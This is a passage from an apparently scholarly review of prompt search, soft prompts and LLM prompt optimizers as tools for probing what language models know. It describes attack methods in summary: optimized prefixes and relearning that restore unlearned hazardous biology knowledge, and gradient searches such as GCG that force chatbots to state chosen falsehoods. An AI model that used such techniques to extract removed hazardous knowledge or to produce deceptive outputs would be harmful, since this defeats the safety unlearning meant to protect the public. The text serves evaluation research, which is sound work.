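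The four models in this test were more confident after the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence that they had some knowledge about the particular question, though for many questions they preferred a wrong token. The hint therefore reveals some knowledge and supplies some information, so the overall share of corrected errors can't be attributed to either alone. The models rarely found the right token when it wasn't supplied from the correct answer. Llama-3.1 8B gained little from trying 36 possible first characters and choosing the continuation it scored highest, because it usually preferred its own wrong start.

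### Facts a model was trained to forget

Researchers have also tried to remove facts from models. Unlearning methods train a model further so that it stops giving certain information, such as private data or dangerous technical knowledge. To check whether the information is gone or just harder to reach, testers try to bring it back with an optimized prompt or a little more training. If it returns, they conclude that it was still in the weights. Like the lower-bound argument, this conclusion assumes that the test adds no information about the answers.

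Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some tests of unlearning teach the model the information they are meant to detect. Their clearest evidence comes from 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model released before the authors were invented, on up to 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose significantly.

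Phi-1.5 comes close to being a network that has learned the language but not the facts, which is the control that was missing for BERT. It could not have known anything about these authors, so there was nothing to reveal. The gain must have come from the training questions, either because the invented biographies and answer options share patterns or because the model got better at multiple-choice tests. A tester who saw the same gain in a model trained to forget the authors might wrongly conclude that it still remembered them. However, the experiment used further training, and optimizing a short prompt may produce a smaller gain.

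For prompts, Feng and colleagues compare amounts of information. An earlier study had used an optimized prefix of 100 tokens to bring a model that had unlearned hazardous biology to nearly 55% on a multiple-choice test of about 1,300 questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prefix can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

while specifying 55% of the answers, each one of four options, takes

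$$1{,}300 \times 0.55 \times \log_2 4 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The prefix could therefore in principle hold all the answers the model got right. Allowing for lucky guesses, it would need to hold even less, roughly 380 bits with the most efficient encoding.

The optimized prompt doesn't necessarily contain the answers just because they would fit in it. The search used fewer than ten examples, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and had no access to the answers to the other 1,290 or so questions. At most, it could have found a pattern the questions share, such as the longest option often being right, or a wording that restores the model's access to what it had learned.

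Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the answers to the whole biology test, used seven of the questions to search for a prefix on that model, and put the prefix in front of every question for the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They see this as support for the idea that an optimized prompt can inject knowledge. But nobody had made the original model forget anything, so the prefix may have revealed knowledge that plain questions missed. The search also measured success on only seven questions, so it had little opportunity to store the answers to the rest in the prefix.

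The apparent recovery also depended on how the model had to answer. With an optimized prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a lettered option but 26.3% when the researchers judged the text it wrote, so a prompt that helps a model pick the right option doesn't necessarily enable it to state the fact.

### Limiting what the test adds

Feng and colleagues conclude that tests should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the various ways people will use it. They also say testers should state an "injection budget", a limit on the information a test may add, but admit that nobody has a good way to measure it.

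By their bit count, a five-token AutoPrompt prompt for LAMA can hold about 74 bits. OptiPrompt's 3,840 numbers can hold about 120,000 bits, at 32 bits each. But even a tight limit on bits wouldn't rule out manufactured answers on LAMA. Singling out one of the benchmark's 21,000 candidate tokens takes fewer than 15 bits, and a prompt that favours "bishop" or "Antarctica" for every subject needs no more than that.

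Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained models on some of the deleted facts and tested them only on others that were meant to be impossible to guess from the first set. This training recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning on facts from their original training. If the tested facts really couldn't be guessed from the first set, most of the supposedly deleted facts were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts added by fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the original training, so results with invented facts may not carry over fully to real ones.

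Some models recover deleted facts after training on so little material that it could hardly contain the answers. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% originally, 29.9% after unlearning, and 62.4% after training on just five samples from outside the deleted material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on sentences with syntax similar to the deleted ones restored the facts almost fully within about 24 steps. Training on sentences that resembled the test questions had much less effect.

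The most direct comparison is with a model that never learned the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses it for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are systems that store fact triples as vectors. After both models receive the same new data, the paper counts

$$\text{leakage} = \text{gain of the unlearned model} - \text{gain of a model retrained without the facts}.$$

The retrained model also regains some of the deleted facts, because they can be predicted from the remaining ones, and the subtraction removes that part. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that retraining a large language model without the facts is too expensive. But experimenters who add the facts themselves can instead use the model from before they added them.

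*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models' loss on the removed facts with the loss expected if they had never learned them. Some models seemed to have forgotten the facts when asked in the phrasings used for unlearning. In other phrasings, their loss on the same facts was on average 2.82 lower than the never-learned level, which makes the right answers about 17 times as probable. Of the models unlearned by methods that train against particular sentences, 77–87% still retained facts by this test. Nobody had optimized the new phrasings on known answers, so a prompt search can't have supplied the facts.

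## Searching for a prompt that produces one chosen answer

A prompt search can also aim at a single answer the experimenter has chosen. Separate test facts can't show whether such a prompt supplies the answer itself, so the main check is whether the search works just as well when the chosen answer is false.

### A claim and its opposite

Suppose a search finds a string of tokens that makes a model name Florence as Dante's birthplace. By the lower-bound argument, the model must know that Dante was born in Florence, because a prompt can only retrieve what is in the weights. But if the same search, aimed at Venice, finds another string that makes the model name Venice, the same argument implies that the model also knows he was born in Venice, which contradicts the first claim.

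A model may well contain conflicting information, since its training text does. But the search would give the same result for every city it can force the model to name, including cities that no text has ever connected with Dante. So the existence of a prompt that produces an answer isn't enough to show that the model knows the answer.

The oracle score that Jiang and colleagues calculated for BERT has a mild form of this problem, because it credits a fact if any of 40 prompts retrieves it. If the pool contained every possible string, the oracle might credit BERT with nearly every fact in the benchmark and nearly every falsehood too.

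How much a successful search shows depends on how often it succeeds with answers that the model doesn't know. Let $K$ mean that the model knows the answer and $F$ that the search finds a prompt for it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(K \mid F)}{P(\text{not } K \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid K)}{P(F \mid \text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)}.$$

If the search succeeds with every answer, the first fraction on the right is 1, and finding a prompt is no evidence that the model knows the answer. If the search succeeds with 90% of the answers the model knows and 30% of the others, the fraction is 3, and finding a prompt is moderate evidence of knowledge.

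The objection doesn't apply to prompts written without regard to the answer. "Dante was born in ___" would be the same sentence if he had been born in Venice, so the model's completion, "Florence", is still informative.

### Forcing the next word

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how often a short prompt can force a chosen next token. They took 8 to 32 tokens of Wikipedia text, picked a target token, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens to put before the text. The search succeeded if the target became the model's most probable next token. They used a simple greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens. For longer prompts, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a descendant of AutoPrompt that also uses gradients to pick tokens.

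These are the results for Falcon-7b, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters:

| Target token | Share reached with at most ten tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| The token that actually comes next in Wikipedia | 97.2 |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model considers most likely | 89.4 |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, likeliest to least likely | 46.4 |

The first row covers 5,000 texts, but the second covers only 25, with 75 targets each. In the two other models tested, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, the search also found prompts that produced more than 97% of the true next tokens and at least 85% of the 75 most likely ones.

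The second row matters most for facts. After a text that ends in "was born in", the 75 most likely tokens would include many cities, nearly all of them wrong. If the search reaches 97% of right answers and 89% of plausible wrong ones, the fraction in Bayes' rule is about 1.09. A successful search should then raise someone's estimate that the model knew the answer from 50% to 52%. This calculation is rough because most next words in Wikipedia don't state a fact, and Falcon would have predicted many of the true ones without any prompt.

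A test of knowledge has to distinguish the true answer from plausible false ones, and the search can easily find prompts that produce those false answers. The search failed more than half the time when the target tokens came from the whole ranking, but most of those tokens would be absurd continuations, such as "whereas" for Dante's birthplace. No test is needed to rule out such answers, so these failures do little to show that the search can test knowledge.

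A search can also fail when a suitable prompt exists. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, so any practical search will miss some prompts. Bhargava and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

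Their results are less surprising given the number of possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or $2^{16}$, so there are $2^{160}$ different prompts of ten tokens, an average of $2^{144}$ for every possible next token. This doesn't guarantee that some prompt produces each token, because the model could give the same few answers to nearly all prompts. But with so many prompts, the model's answer would have to depend very little on the prompt for many tokens to be unreachable.

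Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. Let $Y_\perp$ be the part of the layer's output, computed without a prompt, that is perpendicular to the desired output. A prompt of $k$ tokens can't produce the desired output if

$$\lVert Y_\perp \rVert > k\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the text, the layer's weights and the greatest length of an embedding. Doubling the prompt's length thus doubles the deviation that it might be able to correct. A real model stacks many such layers, and the theorem doesn't say which answers are out of reach for all of them together.

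### Nonsense that yields false statements

Forcing a single token might only reflect a quirk of the network's last step. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that make a chatbot write a complete false statement chosen in advance. They collected common-sense questions with correct answers and changed part of each answer, so that "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs" became "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller". A gradient-guided search started from either the real question or random tokens, and replaced tokens in the prompt to make the false statement as probable as possible. People then judged whether the chatbot's reply matched the false statement.

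| Start of the search | Vicuna-7B (%) | Llama-2-7B-chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The real question, with a few tokens replaced | 92.3 | 53.8 |
| Random tokens | 80.8 | 30.8 |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably had only 26 statements. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but even 21 successes in 26 would show that a search can often find a prompt that produces the chosen answer. Vicuna dated the start of the Second World War to September 2022 and explained it by an American declaration of war on an "Islamic Caliphate", which it cannot have learned from any training text.

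The prompts give some idea of where the false answers come from. Some manufacture the answer by including part of it. The altered version of the Apple question contains "Barry", and the one that makes Napoleon the sixteenth American president contains "Napole". For *Romeo and Juliet*, the search put the invented name "Scult" at the end of a string of nonsense, and Vicuna replied that Scult, a French writer, wrote the play. In other prompts the hint is less obvious. The nonsense string that produces Barry Diller contains "MAC founder" but neither of his names.

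Longer prompts leave more room for hints. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the success rate for searches that started from random tokens rose from 23.1% with 10 tokens to 30.8% with 20 and 65.4% with 30.

Low confidence is sometimes a sign of a forced answer, but not a dependable one. Vicuna's uncertainty about the first word of its reply was usually very low for ordinary questions and higher for searched prompts. Yao and colleagues found that refusing to answer above a certain level of uncertainty would block only 46% of the nonsense prompts, though it would block no ordinary questions. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also found that searched prompts often made an answer far more probable than the real question did.

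Yao and colleagues also prove that an attention layer can produce the output for any chosen token if one can change its input vectors freely. The proof replaces every input vector with the embedding of the chosen token, which is mathematically like telling the model to repeat a word. In a more informative experiment, they adjusted the input vectors to make Vicuna output 99.86% of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The exceptions rarely occur in ordinary questions.

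### How much text one vector can carry

Learned vectors can make a model produce a chosen answer much longer than a sentence. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put a single vector in front of each text and trained it separately, like a soft prompt, to make a frozen model predict that text. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, each from the vector and the tokens before it.

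They used three kinds of text. The first came from old books that were probably in the models' training data. The second was fan fiction published after October 2024, which the models can't have seen. The third consisted of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table shows the longest texts that one vector could make each model reproduce, in tokens:

| Model | Old books | New fan fiction | Random words |
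|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The models did no better on the old books than on the fan fiction, so having seen a text in training made no visible difference. As with the birthplaces, making a model recite a page of a novel with a learned vector is no evidence that the model had learned the page, because another vector would make it recite a page written last week.

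The models do contribute their ability to predict ordinary language, so the vector could carry more tokens of prose than of random words, about twice as many in the two largest models. To separate the vector's contribution from the model's, Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector lowers the model's total uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was about 4,900 bits for the books, 4,800 for the fan fiction and 4,500 for the random words. The vector's capacity is thus roughly the same whatever the text, and a text fits if the model's uncertainty about it is below that capacity.

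The theoretical limit is much higher. If a vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each and the vocabulary is $V$, the vector can specify at most

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, with 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this gives about 1,930 tokens. In practice, one vector raised the number of correctly predicted tokens in the books by about 430. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 of them were enough for 7,168 tokens.

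*Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) goes further by having a frozen model produce many tokens in a single pass, without reading each token before producing the next. The paper also reports that vectors trained for the same text from different starting points often end up far apart. No single vector therefore represents a text, and comparing two vectors wouldn't reveal that they encode the same one.

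Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that almost every GPT-style network can produce any given sentence when given suitable input vectors. They also made GPT-2 output a sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

### Counting bits

The prompts above were each made for one answer or one text, whereas a relation-level prompt has to work for hundreds of subjects. Counting the bits shows how much harder it would be for such a prompt to contain the answers.

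Each token from the 28,996-token version of BERT's vocabulary carries $\log_2 28{,}996 \approx 14.8$ bits, so a five-token prompt can hold about 74 bits. One answer takes only 14.8 bits, a fifth of that capacity, so a prompt's success in producing one chosen answer is little evidence that the model already knew it.

For a whole relation, one needs to know how many bits the answers take on average. This number, the entropy, is small if a few answers are very common. LAMA's relations have 830 facts and 151 distinct answers on average. If all 151 were equally frequent, each fact would take 7.2 bits, but Jiang and colleagues report an average entropy of only 3.6. They don't give the unit. If it is bits, the answers to one relation take about

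$$830 \times 3.6 \approx 3{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

If the logarithms are natural, the figure is about 4,300 bits. Either way, a five-token prompt can't contain the list, because its 74 bits would cover about 20 of the 830 answers. A hard prompt would need about 200 tokens to hold them all, even with perfect encoding.

The prompt does have enough bits to encode a tendency, such as a preference for "bishop". The bit count therefore rules out one way of manufacturing answers but not this one, which Zhong and colleagues found in AutoPrompt's prompts.

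Yu and colleagues proved related limits for hard prompts. For some sets of questions, changing the prompt can't make a model with fixed weights give every possible list of answers, provided that prompt length is suitably limited. They also proved that if a model can't solve a task without a prompt, adding one much shorter than the task probably won't enable it to. With a prompt much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. This is an extreme form of prompt bias, in which the question hardly affects the answer.

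### Why soft prompts escape the limit

The same count gives a very different result for soft prompts:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One answer from BERT's vocabulary | 15 |
| Five-token hard prompt | 74 |
| All answers to an average LAMA relation | 3,000–4,300 |
| Five vectors of 768 numbers, at 32 bits per number | 123,000 |

OptiPrompt's five vectors could thus hold the whole list about 30 times over if BERT could use every bit of them. It surely can't, but measurements by Kuratov and colleagues allow a more realistic estimate. They measured 380 to 500 bits per vector, depending on the kind of text, for Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to BERT-base and also uses vectors of 768 numbers. At that rate, five vectors would hold roughly 1,900 to 2,500 bits. That would be enough for more than 40% of the answers, perhaps as many as 80%, and ten vectors might hold them all.

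This estimate is generous because reciting a list in a fixed order is easier than giving the right item when asked about each subject. BERT is also a different kind of model from Pythia. Still, the estimate shows that a soft prompt's size does not prevent it from holding a memorised list.

Soft prompts have limits. Meyer and colleagues proved that once the number of questions passes a threshold that depends on the model, the share of possible answer lists that soft prompts can produce falls exponentially as questions are added. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts steer even untrained networks very effectively but can't make a model match every target. In one experiment, a model had learned to predict tosses of coins with many different biases, but no soft prompt could adapt it optimally to a mixture of just two coins.

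### What separate test facts guarantee

If a soft prompt is large enough to store a list of answers, we need separate test facts to keep memorisation from inflating its score. The search never receives the answers to the test facts, so the prompt can't contain a list of them, however large it is. A soft prompt that had memorised 800 people's birthplaces would do no better than before on anyone else's. The score on the test facts is therefore a fair estimate of how well the prompt works on new facts of the same kind.

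Accuracy on the test facts isn't necessarily a fair estimate of knowledge. Keeping those facts out of training only prevents a prompt from benefiting from what is particular to the training facts. The patterns that Zhong and colleagues found in both sets, such as frequent answers, still help on the test facts.

For hard prompts, the bit count provides a second guarantee, which limits how far the score on the training facts themselves can mislead. A search can do well on its training facts by luck, since it picks the best of very many prompts. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a standard bound to this problem. In terms of accuracy $A$, for one prompt of $L$ tokens and $n$ training facts, it holds with probability $1 - \delta$ that

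$$A_{\text{new}} \ge A_{\text{train}} - \sqrt{\frac{L \ln |V| + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $L \ln |V|$ is the prompt's size, measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits. For five BERT tokens, 800 facts and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.18. A prompt that gets 60% of its training facts right should therefore get at least about 42% of new facts right, if both sets come from the same source.

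The bound becomes useless when there are few examples. With ten training facts instead of 800, it allows a drop of 165 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the same observation about bounds based on simply counting all possible prompts, and looks for bounds that use more information about which prompts are likely to be good.

Akinwande and colleagues had already tried one such refinement, which counts a prompt as smaller if a language model assigns it a high probability as text. For image classifiers that use written descriptions of each class, this gave error bounds within a few points of the true error on some tests. It would help little with AutoPrompt's prompts, because a language model assigns them almost as low a probability as tokens drawn at random. Kervadec and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 30,000 for such prompts.

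Yu and colleagues showed that the dependence on length isn't just an artefact of the method. The number of training facts needed for a hard prompt's performance to carry over to new facts grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. LAMA's 800 facts are ample for a five-token prompt. Soft prompts consist of continuous numbers, so one can't simply count the possible prompts, and a good score on the training facts guarantees much less about new ones.

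### Judging a prompt by its length

Searching for a prompt that produces a single answer can still be useful if researchers measure how much information the prompt had to contain, rather than whether such a prompt exists. A prompt that tells a model to repeat a page must include the page. If a five-word prompt makes the model write the whole page, the rest of the information must have come from the weights.

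Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this idea into a test for whether a model has memorised a text. For a model $M$ and a text $y$, they define the adversarial compression ratio as

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly $y$, and the bars stand for length in tokens. A text from the training data counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1, so that the prompt is shorter than the text.

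Nobody can try every prompt, so they approximate the shortest one with an algorithm called MiniPrompt:

1. It starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps to make the model output the text.
2. If that works, it starts again with one token fewer.
3. If it fails, it starts again with five tokens more and allows 20% more steps.
4. It stops when it has no untried length left between its failures and its successes, or when it reaches a maximum length.

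One search on Llama-2-7B-chat added two tokens, "Iron imper", to the request "Give me a famous quote". The chatbot replied with a long quote that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". The second token contains the start of the first word, but the rest of the quote had to come from the model.

### Controls for the compression test

The test would be worthless if short prompts could produce any text. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this mainly on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. These are the shares of texts that counted as memorised by Pythia-1.4B:

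| Text | Memorised (%) |
|---|---|
| Random strings of 3 to 17 tokens | 0 |
| News sentences from November 2023, after the model's training | 0 |
| Famous quotes | 47 |
| The same quotes, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11 |

Some random sentences from Wikipedia also counted as memorised, and larger Pythia models had memorised more of the famous quotes. When the researchers replaced GCG with a search that uses no gradients, the prompts were slightly longer but the pattern was the same, so the result doesn't seem to depend on using GCG.

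The first control was almost certain to pass, whatever the model had learned. With the usual way of generating text, each prompt produces one output. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one such string in 50,000 can be produced by a shorter prompt. Among 100 random strings, the expected number is practically zero.

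The news sentences are a much better control. A language model can predict a good deal of ordinary English, so a short hint might have been enough to produce an ordinary sentence it had never seen. The search could force the model to write such sentences, but never with a prompt shorter than the sentence itself. This supports the reply to the argument about P and not-P, because the search can produce both text the model learned and text it never learned, but the unlearned text is measurably harder to produce.

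A short prompt such as "count from 1 to 1,000" can make a chatbot write a very long text that it need not have memorised, and the researchers set such cases aside. The number of texts that count as memorised also depends on the chosen threshold of 1. Far fewer qualify if a text must instead compress better than it does with an ordinary compression program for short strings. MiniPrompt may also overlook some memorised texts because it can miss the shortest prompt.

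Paraphrasing the texts cut the share that counted as memorised from 47% to 11%, which shows that the test mostly detects exact wording. Someone who knows a quote can usually recognise or restate its idea. Knowing a fact is more like knowing that idea, because it shouldn't depend on one particular sentence.

A short prompt can produce this factual Wikipedia sentence from the experiment: "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Many articles about buildings follow the same formula. If the prompt contained something like "Burton" and "Indianapolis", the model would need to supply only the formula, and the fact would have come from the prompt. The compression ratio doesn't show whether the prompt or the model supplied the city.

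### Shortest prompts for true and false answers

One could adapt the idea to facts by comparing how many extra tokens different answers require. Let $\ell(a \mid s)$ be the smallest number of tokens that must be added to a question about subject $s$ to get answer $a$. If a model knows that Dante was born in Florence but doesn't give that answer to the plain question, it should need fewer added tokens to answer Florence than to answer Venice. This comparison takes account of the argument about P and not-P, because it assumes that both answers are possible and measures which one needs fewer tokens.

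Some answers are easier to force for every subject, so the comparison needs a control for prompt bias. An invented person $x$ could provide it:

$$\Delta = \left[\ell(\text{Venice} \mid \text{Dante}) - \ell(\text{Florence} \mid \text{Dante})\right] - \left[\ell(\text{Venice} \mid x) - \ell(\text{Florence} \mid x)\right].$$

Suppose Florence takes one added token for Dante and Venice takes three, while for the invented person Florence takes two and Venice takes three. Florence then takes two fewer tokens than Venice for Dante and one fewer for the invented person. The one-token difference for the invented person reflects a general bias toward Florence, so we subtract it from Dante's two, and $\Delta$ is 1.

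But LAMA's answers are single tokens, so an answer can't be longer than its prompt, and its compression ratio can't exceed 1, unless the model gives the answer without any prompt. Prompt lengths for right and wrong answers can't differ much either, because adding the one-token word "Venice" to a prompt may be enough to make the model say it. Having the fact stored in the model therefore shortens the prompt by at most one token, or about 15 bits, and a search can easily miss the shortest prompt by more than that.

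The Falcon-7b results confirm that prompt length is a crude measure for single tokens. Among the targets the search reached, those with very low initial probability needed prompts about as long as the likely ones did. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary needed prompts of four tokens or fewer. If prompt length hardly reflects even the model's own probabilities, it is unlikely to show whether the model gives Florence a slightly higher probability than Venice.

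Longer answers would leave more room for prompts to differ, but the difference would again be only a token or so if the answers differed in one word. For example, prompts for "Dante was born in Florence in 1265" and prompts for the same sentence with a different city would have to produce mostly the same text.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran a simpler test on a Llama-2 chatbot that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They compared the probabilities of true and false answers to questions about the books. The true answers were clearly more probable before this training and remained more probable after it, by a smaller margin. No prompt had been fitted to the answers, so prompt search can't explain the difference. But a true answer can also be more probable because it is the more common or natural phrase.

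They also searched for prompts that would make the chatbot willing to answer, without giving the search any information about the true answer. With these prompts, the chatbot answered 57% of the questions correctly before the training and 50% after. The search might have changed how willing the chatbot was to answer, but it had no true answer to put into the prompt.

Comparing prompt lengths is much more useful when one prompt has to serve many facts. Suppose a relation has 830 facts, the most common answer accounts for 20% of them, and a five-token prompt gets 400 right. Shuffling the answers among the subjects keeps their frequencies but makes most of them false. Always giving the most common answer would still get 166 of the shuffled answers right. A standard probability bound shows that reaching 400 by picking a lucky prompt would require a choice among at least about $2^{235}$ prompts,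 which means at least 16 tokens.

The true answers would thus need at least 11 fewer tokens than the shuffled ones, a far larger difference than a single birthplace could produce. The difference must come from a real connection between subjects and answers, and a five-token prompt is too short to contain that connection for each subject. Some of the difference could still come from guesses based on names, because shuffling also separates a French-sounding name like Jean Marais from the answer "French".

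## Prompts written from examples or by another language model

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt need gradients, which users of commercial models usually can't obtain. Prompt optimizers for current models therefore tend to work in plain English. A second language model is given the questions that the first one got wrong and rewrites the instructions, and the optimizer keeps the version that scores best on labelled examples. Anyone can read the finished prompt and look for hints in it. But the rewriting model can add answers to the prompt, either from its own training or from the correct answers to the failed questions, which it is often given.

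### One round of rewriting

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used a typical version, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in both roles. With 200 labelled examples, one round goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini answers 100 training questions using a short handwritten instruction. Suppose it gets 80 right.
2. The optimizer puts the instruction and the 20 failed examples into a new request. It asks GPT-4o-mini to analyse the failures and write revised instructions that keep the task and the answer format the same.
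3. GPT-4o-mini answers the other 100 questions, the validation set, with each revision.
4. The best revision becomes the starting point for the next round.

After at most three rounds, Krazius and colleagues scored the winner on 200 separate test questions.

The easiest way to fix an error is to write its answer into the prompt, so the wording of the request in step 2 matters. In the *TextResNet* (2026) template, the request is for a prompt that is "immune to the observed failure modes across ALL future inputs". The validation set also guards against prompts that list answers but, as with AutoPrompt, it doesn't guard against hints that help on both the training and validation sets.

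Early rewrites can be extensive. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the optimizer changed an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five sections in the first round and 1.3 in later ones. More rounds don't always help. In an exploratory test on legal questions about hearsay, test accuracy fell by more than five points after the first round, whether or not the optimizer received a report on which answers its last edit had fixed or broken.

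### How much the scores rise

Krazius and colleagues compared rewriting with showing the model solved examples. They ran each method with 100, 200 and 300 labelled examples, and this table shows the range of accuracy (in %) across those runs. Fact Checker is a test of factual verification.

| Method | Average of six tests | Fact Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74.5 | 80.5 |
| Rewritten instruction | 74.0–74.3 | 79.5–81.5 |
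| All the solved examples in the prompt | 76.9–77.8 | 81.5–86.5 |
| The five most similar solved examples | 75.8–78.3 | 84.5–86.5 |

Rewriting did not help on average. That isn't surprising for facts, because the same model did the rewriting and the answering, so rewriting could add little that the model didn't already know. The solved examples did better on Fact Checker, but the six-point difference is only 12 questions.

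*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four kinds of optimizer on models newer than GPT-4o-mini, mostly Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash. It compared each optimized prompt with the original on the same day because scores drifted from day to day. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, five methods all scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. An optimizer that rewrites prompts based on the errors ran for 28 rounds and accepted no revisions.

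On part of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the optimizer did add specialist rules, such as one about a notation for chemical structures, but they brought no improvement. The model got only two or three of 30 questions right with each prompt, so this comparison could easily have missed a modest gain. A second run with 100 questions also found no significant difference.

The exception was a financial-analysis task on OpenAI's gpt-6, where the optimized prompt raised the score from 0.70 to 0.89, though elsewhere the paper puts the gain at 0.14. Yang and Li attribute about 0.105 of the gain to better instructions and about 0.035 to scoring rules that the optimizer inferred from its failures, including the warning "violations score zero". These rules raised the score by telling the model how its answers would be graded, and they contain no knowledge of finance.

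Yang and Li conclude that prompt optimization can fix format errors but can't make up for missing knowledge. Their tests support this for the optimizers they used, but a prompt can still supply facts that someone writes into it.

### Which edits go with gains

Some edits can help and others do harm even when the average gain is near zero. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked at individual edits from three optimizers, five language models and 11 reasoning benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts. GPT-4o rated every prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and irrelevant material, and the researchers used a text search to find inserted phrases such as "make sure to".

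For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy with the change after other edits:

$$\text{difference} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{j \in B} w_j Y_j}{\sum_{j \in B} w_j}.$$

Here $A$ contains the edits of the kind in question, $B$ contains all the others, and $Y_i$ is the change in accuracy after edit $i$. The weight $w_i$ is larger for edits that were unlikely given the earlier prompt, which makes the two groups more comparable. Four associations survived a correction for testing so many combinations:

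| The edit adds | Benchmark type | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| prompts to reflect on one's reasoning | sequential tasks | +6.2 |
| redundant or irrelevant material | sequential tasks | −6.0 |
| reminders such as "make sure to" | arithmetic | −10.3 |
| demands to be brief or simple | logic | −8.3 |

These numbers rest on less evidence than the size of the dataset suggests. Both results for sequential tasks come from one dataset involving the last letters of words, and the arithmetic result comes mostly from 64 edits on one benchmark. Gong and Wen also warn that an optimizer may insert reminders when a prompt is already performing badly, in which case the reminders didn't cause the poor performance.

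A small experiment by Gong and Wen shows that these associations could be misleading. Edits that mentioned step-by-step reasoning were associated with slightly lower arithmetic scores, though not significantly. But when they added a structured step-by-step instruction to 25 arithmetic questions for a small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 28% to 60%.

None of the benchmarks mainly tests factual recall, and none of the categories covers added facts. The analysis is therefore more useful for judging instructions than for deciding where a factual answer came from.

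### Wording that resembles the training text

An optimizer can also rewrite a prompt without trying to raise accuracy at all. In 2024, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, had GPT-4o rewrite instructions to make their three-word sequences either more or less common in a model's training text. The idea was that familiar wording would encourage a model to recall what it had read. These are the accuracies (%) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

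| Model | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 36.4 | 29.8 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned to follow instructions | 29.0 | 10.0 |

The two instructions for OLMo are nearly synonymous. The common wording is "a single word or concise phrase", and the rare wording is "a clear and specific word or brief phrase". Neither contains a hint about any trivia answer, and the optimizer was rewarded for word frequency rather than accuracy. The difference in recall can't come from fitting a prompt to known answers, so this is a fairly clean case of wording affecting recall.

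It is less clear that familiarity was the reason. Wang and colleagues compared one pair of prompts for each family of models and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. A model asked for something "clear and specific" might write a longer answer and be marked wrong for that reason. This could explain the 19-point gap for the instruction-tuned OLMo, which is presumably more sensitive to such requests.

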